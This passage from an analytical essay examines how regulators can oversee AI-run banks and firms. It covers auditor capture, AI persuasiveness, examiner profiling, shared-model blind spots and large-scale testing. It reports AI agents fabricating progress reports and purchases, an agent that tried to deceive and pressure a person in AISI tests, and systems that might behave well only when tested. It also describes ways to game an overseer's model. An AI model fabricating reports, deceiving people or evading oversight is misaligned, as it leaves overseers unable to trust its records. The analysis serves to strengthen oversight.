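A waiting period might have less effect on an AI-run firm, however. Brezis and Weiss expect waiting to work because the promised job may never come. If an AI-run firm keeps the same AI system and a record of its promises, the chance of getting the job might fall by only 5% a year, rather than the 10% in the earlier example, and would take between thirteen and fourteen years to halve. But a software update could erase an informal promise overnight.

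Third-party assignment and separate funding depend least on anyone's motives. Under random assignment, as in Gujarat, a factory can't reward an auditor by rehiring him, whether people or software run the factory. Likewise, a regulator funded by a formula receives the same amount whether or not it has annoyed anyone.

Under both rules, a company that could once influence only its own auditor has a reason to influence the official who decides which auditors are eligible, and success would affect every company's audits. Kulveit and colleagues expect companies to use the wealth they gain from AI to shape policy and public opinion. They also warn that a state funded mainly by taxes on AI profits would have little reason to represent its citizens. A regulator funded by levies on AI-run firms could have a smaller version of this problem, since those firms would pay its staff. But a single assigning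 official is easier to protect than hundreds of auditors. The law could require her to publish every contact with the companies and to assign auditors by lot.

For-cause protection works as well against an AI-run organization as against a human-run one, because it is still politicians who can dismiss overseers. It no longer works very well in the United States, where the Supreme Court has let the president dismiss FTC commissioners at will.

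### How persuasive AI systems are

The seven channels cover favours, threats, friendship and control over evidence. An organization may not need any of them if it can talk the overseer into agreeing with it.

*AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* (Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues, 2026) reports four experiments with 6,923 people and 18,978 conversations, run between October 2025 and May 2026. In the first three, participants rated their agreement with a British policy proposal from 0 to 100, discussed it by text with a human or an AI system without being told which, and rated it again. A comparison group chatted with an AI system about a neutral topic. The human persuaders could win prizes of up to £1,000, or £10 for random members of the public.

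| Human persuaders | Shift in agreement they achieved, in points | AI's lead over them, in points |
|---|---|---|
| Random members of the public | 4.7 | 8.2 |
| Winners of a persuasion tournament | 7.2 | 5.6 |
| Professional canvassers | 6.9 | 5.9 |
| Elite debaters, including four world champions | 8.3 | 4.6 |
| The debaters after coaching with the AI system | 9.7 | 4.1 |

The AI systems' lead over the coached debaters seems to come from volume. The AI systems averaged 294 words per reply and answered in under a second, while the debaters wrote 54 words in about 95 seconds. When the researchers made the AI systems write at human length and speed, the lead disappeared. The number of checkable claims in a conversation predicted its effect better than the number of accurate claims did. Participants could barely tell when a persuader's claims were false.

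In the fourth experiment, people could give part of a £1 bonus to Save the Children. Talking to the AI system raised the average donation by 21 pence relative to the comparison group, while talking to canvassers from a firm that had raised money for the charity for years raised it by 7 pence.

In a follow-up five to ten months after the policy conversations, the AI systems' effect had fallen from 12.9 points to 1.9, and the human persuaders' effect was no longer detectable. In the donation experiment, neither effect was detectable after about four and a half months. Fading matters less in a bank examination than in an election campaign, because an examiner who believes the bank for three weeks may sign her report during those weeks.

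These participants were online volunteers discussing policy with strangers, whereas a bank examiner judges evidence in her own field and expects the bank to defend itself. The AI systems' lead was smaller among people who already knew more about the issue (5.4 points, compared with 7.0), but even they were not experts. Britain's AI Security Institute (AISI) funded the work and employs several of the researchers. Hackenburg and colleagues mention auditors of AI systems as possible targets of persuasion but didn't test any. An agent may also use cruder methods without being told to. AISI's *Incident Report* describes one that tried to deceive and pressure an outside person during deliberately permissive tests in July 2026. The person refused, and investigators found no resulting harm.

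None of the seven rules in the table limits how much an organization may say to its overseer. The experiment with slower, shorter messages suggests that such a limit could help. A regulator might accept one written answer of fixed length to each question, along with the underlying records, and refuse live chat with the bank's systems. The examiner could then discuss the answer with colleagues before replying. A short answer might leave out something useful, so the limit should apply to argument and not to data.

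### A bank that remembers every examiner

In a company run by people, rotating overseers breaks two kinds of familiarity. The new overseer lacks the personal ties that led her predecessor to trust the people being checked, and those people don't yet know her habits, such as which files she reads first and which explanations satisfy her.

An AI-run bank might not have to start over when a new examiner arrives. It could record every question examiners asked, how it answered and whether they pursued the matter. The bank would then already have detailed information about how the new examiner's agency works, and about her too if she had visited before, while she would know little about the bank. Warmth may not take years to develop either, since people in the donation experiment rated the AI system as more empathetic and enjoyable to talk to than the canvassers.

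This can turn a useful rule into a harmful one. In the first invented example of rotation, discovery (d) fell from 0.8 to 0.7, and only a rise in reporting (r) could make up for it. If the bank can use its records to win over the new examiner as easily as the old one, r stays at 0.5 and the quality of oversight falls from 0.40 to 0.35.

A law could forbid the bank to build profiles of individual examiners. But the bank has legitimate reasons to keep its correspondence with examiners, and a capable system could reconstruct much of a profile from it. A regulator could make the profile less useful by sending questions in its own name and in a standard format, so that the bank doesn't know which examiner wrote them.

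The regulator can also keep better records. Rotation loses so much knowledge partly because examiners carry a lot of it in their heads. If the agency recorded its dealings with the bank as thoroughly as the bank did, it would lose less when an examiner left. But her replacement would also inherit some of her judgements, a problem that also arises when audit partners shadow the people they will replace.

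### Successors who use the same model

The threat of exposure by a successor works only if the successor might notice what the current overseer kept quiet about. Human examiners differ in training, experience and temperament. If they all rely on the same AI model to read a bank's files, they may differ much less in what they notice.

Suppose two examiners each miss 20% of a bank's problems. If their mistakes are independent, both miss 4%. If both depend entirely on one model and it misses the same things each time, both miss the same 20%, and the second examination finds nothing new. Now suppose the model misses some hidden losses, and the first examiner learns about them from a borrower but doesn't report them. A successor who relies on the same model will probably miss them too, so the first examiner is unlikely to be caught.

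The bank may also have access to that model. KPMG needed stolen lists to learn what inspectors would look at, but a bank that could license the examiners' model could submit drafts of its own reports and see what the model flagged, without bribing anyone or breaking into anything. If each differently worded draft had an independent 0.5% chance of passing, a bank that tried 1,000 drafts would have a 99% chance of finding one that passed.

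Regulators could respond by rotating the model along with the examiner, or by running two models from different developers and investigating where they disagree. They could also keep their choice of model secret. However, there are only a few leading developers, and models trained on similar data may share faults even if different companies built them. An examiner who reads a random sample of files without AI help provides a check on all the models.

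An AI system that did the overseeing may have no career, income or reputation to lose, so L in the condition p × L > B could be close to zero. As with the older loan officers at the Argentine bank, the threat of exposure may not influence it. But it also has no use for a job offer, so B may be close to zero too. Its honesty would depend on how its developer trained it and who could change its instructions. The penalty for a false report would therefore have to fall on the developer or the agency's managers, who have something to lose.

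### Tools supplied by the overseen party

Bans on non-audit services don't cover AI tools that a client supplies to its auditor. Such a tool can influence the auditor in several ways at once. A discount on the tool works like a fee, a threat to withdraw it works like a threat of dismissal, and the tool may also determine which documents the auditor sees first.

Hackenburg and colleagues argue that even if all sides in politics can use the same persuasive AI, its suppliers can decide which positions it will promote, so the suppliers may gain power rather than the users. An AI developer whose models help to audit it would have a similar advantage, even if it didn't design the audit tool to hide anything. If the tool and the developer's own systems came from the same model, the tool might fail to flag mistakes those systems make.

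A regulator can test for this by planting, for example, 100 errors in copies of the supplier's records and 100 similar errors in copies of other companies' records. If the tool found 90 at the other companies but only 60 at the supplier, the auditor should not use it to audit the supplier. A tool that could recognize planted errors could pass the test anyway, and the test wouldn't cover kinds of error the regulator hadn't thought of.

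A stricter rule would require the overseer to buy its tools at the ordinary price from someone other than the overseen party, and to run them on its own computers. Evaluators of AI developers can't always do this, because they need access to the developer's model to test it, but they can still use a different company's model to analyse the results.

### Why AI-run firms might be easier to oversee

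A company can log every message and software action of its AI agents, while human managers can make decisions in a corridor and leave no record. Examiners can also use the log to reconstruct what an agent knew when it made a decision. To test an AI lender for favouritism, an examiner could submit pairs of invented applications that differ in one respect, as many times as she liked, rather than infer it from past loans as she must with a human lender.

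A regulator could detect rare misbehaviour in an AI system by testing it thousands of times, which would be impossible with a human loan officer. If a system misbehaves in a share q of cases, the chance of seeing no misbehaviour in n independent tests is (1 − q)ⁿ. If it misbehaves once in 100 cases, 1,000 tests would almost certainly reveal it. If it misbehaves once in 1,000 cases, 1,000 tests would still have a 37% chance of revealing nothing, but 3,000 tests would cut that to about 5%.

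This case is strong, but it depends on several conditions:

1. *The records describe what happened.* At HurumoAI, a start-up that the journalist Evan Ratliff ran with AI agents as his senior colleagues, one agent gave a detailed report of a 40% improvement in mobile performance when nobody had done any development work. Rock-Torcivia (2026), in *A journalist created a startup run almost entirely by AI agents*, reports that such inventions then stayed in the agents' memory as facts. Ratliff put the made-up share of what they told him at 10%. An Andon Labs agent that bought supplies for a conference likewise noted purchases it had not made, according to Lichtenberg. Overseers therefore need logs that the agents can't write or edit, such as payment records held by another company.
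2. *The overseer tests the system that is actually in use.* A copy without the live system's memory, instructions and connections to other software may behave differently. The bank must also tell the regulator when it changes any of these.
3. *The system can't tell a test from ordinary business.* If it can, 3,000 clean tests may show only that it behaves well in tests. Real applications from past years, with the names changed, would be harder to recognize than invented ones.
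4. *The overseer can cope with the volume.* If a bank makes 10,000 lending decisions a month and each produces 50 pages of logs, an examiner who reads 200 pages a day would need 2,500 days to read one month's logs. She will need AI help, which brings back the danger of a shared model.
5. *The law gives the overseer the records and a copy of the system.* The Illinois act lets AI developers forbid an auditor to copy documents, which would rule out much of this testing.

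A regulator can impose most of these conditions when it licenses an AI-run bank, because it has more leverage than the bank at that point. They will be harder to add once customers depend on the bank and its owners can afford to lobby against them. But no law can guarantee the third condition.

### A new examiner at an AI-run bank

A hypothetical bank has five human directors, and AI systems do nearly everything else. The systems keep extending the repayment dates on $400 million of property loans, so none of the loans counts as overdue. The previous examiner has just left after five years, and her replacement knows none of this.

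The bank can't choose its examiner, but it could change its charter and move to another regulator. A bar on moving during a formal enforcement action wouldn't stop it, because the examiner hasn't found anything yet. Her salary doesn't depend on her report, so the bank can't use fees to influence her directly, although the agency would lose the bank's levies if it left. The bank also offers her team free use of its document search system. Bans on consulting don't cover this offer, but she would be wise to refuse it.

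Rotation has removed her predecessor's ties to the bank. But the bank still has five years of correspondence showing that the agency's examiners usually request the 20 largest loans and rarely ask about extensions. It could keep the extended loans out of the top 20 by splitting them into smaller ones. It could also suggest to her that it will need a human adviser on regulation in a couple of years. A cooling-off period that barred her from working there for one year would make the job only slightly less appealing.

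The bank's greatest advantage is information. When she asks about the extensions, its system sends a fluent explanation with dozens of supporting claims. She can't check them all, and if she asks about one, she gets dozens more. She does better to use sources that don't depend on what the bank tells her. She can request payment records from the company that processes the borrowers' transfers, and she can compare the bank's ratings with those that other lenders give the same borrowers, as researchers did in Argentina.

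If she persists, the bank can lobby politicians. Its systems could write a different letter to every member of the committee that oversees her agency, but an agency that funds itself from levies doesn't need the committee to approve its budget. Civil service law gives her some protection against dismissal, but the head of her agency may have none, and could remove the finding from her report before anyone outside saw it.

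Suppose that she finds the extended loans and that keeping quiet is worth $150,000 to her, mostly because of the possible job. If someone later discovers her silence, she loses $400,000 in future earnings. Reporting is the better choice for her if the chance of discovery is above 37.5%. A successor with different tools and habits might have a 50% chance of finding the loans, which is enough. If the successor relies on the same AI model, and that model tends to miss extensions, the chance might be only 20%, and she would be better off keeping quiet.

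The agency could restore the threat of discovery without moving anyone. Each year it could choose a quarter of its banks at random and have a second team re-examine them with another developer's model. If that team had a 50% chance of finding the loans in each re-examination, the chance of it finding them within five years would be about 49%. Including the successor's 20% chance, the total chance of discovery would be about 59%, assuming that the examinations are independent. The examiner would then expect to lose about $236,000 by staying silent, more than the $150,000 she would gain. The re-examinations only need to deter the examiner, so they could work even if the threat of discovery had no effect on the bank's systems.
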